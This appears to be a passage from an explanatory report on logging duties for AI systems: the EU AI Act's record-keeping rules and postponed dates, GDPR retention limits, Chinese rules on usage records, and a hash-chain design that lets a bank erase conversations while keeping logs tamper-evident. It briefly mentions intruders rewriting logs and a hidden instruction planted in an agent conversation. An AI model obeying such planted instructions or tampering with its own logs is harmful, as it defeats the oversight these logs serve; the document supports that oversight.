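The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and let companies monitor the system in use. Suppliers and users of these systems must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. The act specifies the logs' contents in detail only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who checked the result.

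These duties do not apply yet, because the EU amended the act in 2026 to postpone them. For systems on the act's list of sensitive uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, the date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as lifts, it moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Even then, the bank's fraud model would probably be exempt, because the act's entry on credit scoring excludes systems that detect financial fraud. A model that decides who gets a loan would be covered. Keeping logs for six months would have preserved the first note from OpenAI's agents, which was 68 days old. But the act does not require logs to be tamper-evident, so a company could keep them for the full period on a machine where an intruder can rewrite them.

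The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies to the same logs whenever they concern identifiable people. It allows companies to process personal data to protect their networks, but they may collect only what they need for a stated purpose and keep it in identifiable form only as long as that purpose requires. It sets no fixed retention period, so a bank that wants to keep prompts for a year has to justify that length, for instance by showing how long it took to discover past attacks. The GDPR still covers logs in which hashes replace names if the bank can link the hashes to people. The AI Act's six-month minimum applies unless data-protection law requires something else, so a company cannot justify keeping every conversation in full just by citing that minimum.

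Rules in force since August 2023 also forbid providers of public generative AI services in mainland China from unlawfully keeping input and usage records that can identify a user, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter*.

A log can be protected against tampering and still allow deletion. Removing an entry would break a simple hash chain, so the bank can store each conversation's text and a random number outside the chain, and put only a hash of the two in it. Suppose a customer asks the bank to erase a conversation with the disputes agent, and no other duty requires the bank to keep it. The bank deletes the text and the random number. The chain still verifies, and without the random number nobody can test guesses about the text against the hash. Copies in write-once storage need another method, such as encrypting each customer's text with a separate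 key and destroying that key on request. An investigator will then see that a conversation took place at 14:05 and that the bank later erased it, but won't be able to tell whether it contained a hidden instruction.
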